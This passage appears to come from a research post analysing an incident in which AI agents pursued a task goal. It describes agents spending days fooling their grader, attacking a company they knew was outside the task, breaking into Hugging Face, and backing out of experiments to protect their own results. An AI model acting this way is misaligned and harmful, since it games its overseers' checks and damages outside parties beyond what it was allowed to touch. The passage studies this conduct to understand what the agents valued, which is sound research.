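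| What the agents might have valued | Behaviour that fits | Behaviour that is harder to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Passing their own task | Days of work on fooling the grader | Volunteering for experiments that could end their own run |
| As many agents as possible passing | Sharing discoveries freely | Backing out of experiments to protect their own result |
| Following instructions | Accepting assignments from other agents | Attacking a company they knew was outside the task |
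| Passing without harming outsiders | Vetoing the email to the dataset's owner | Breaking into Hugging Face |

A utility function that combined all four values could fit everything in the table, but we would have to choose the weights after seeing what the agents did. Different weights would fit equally well because, as in the umbrella example, we don't know exactly what each agent believed. An agent that volunteered may have cared more about its peers than one that refused, or it may have thought its own chance of passing was lower.

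To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to put the same model in the same position many times and change one thing at a time. They could tell some agents that nobody would read their transcripts, give others a task they could solve, and remove the messages from peers for a third group. If a set of weights fitted to the agents' choices in some of these tests predicted their choices in the rest, that would be good evidence for a stable utility function. METR couldn't run such tests on the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
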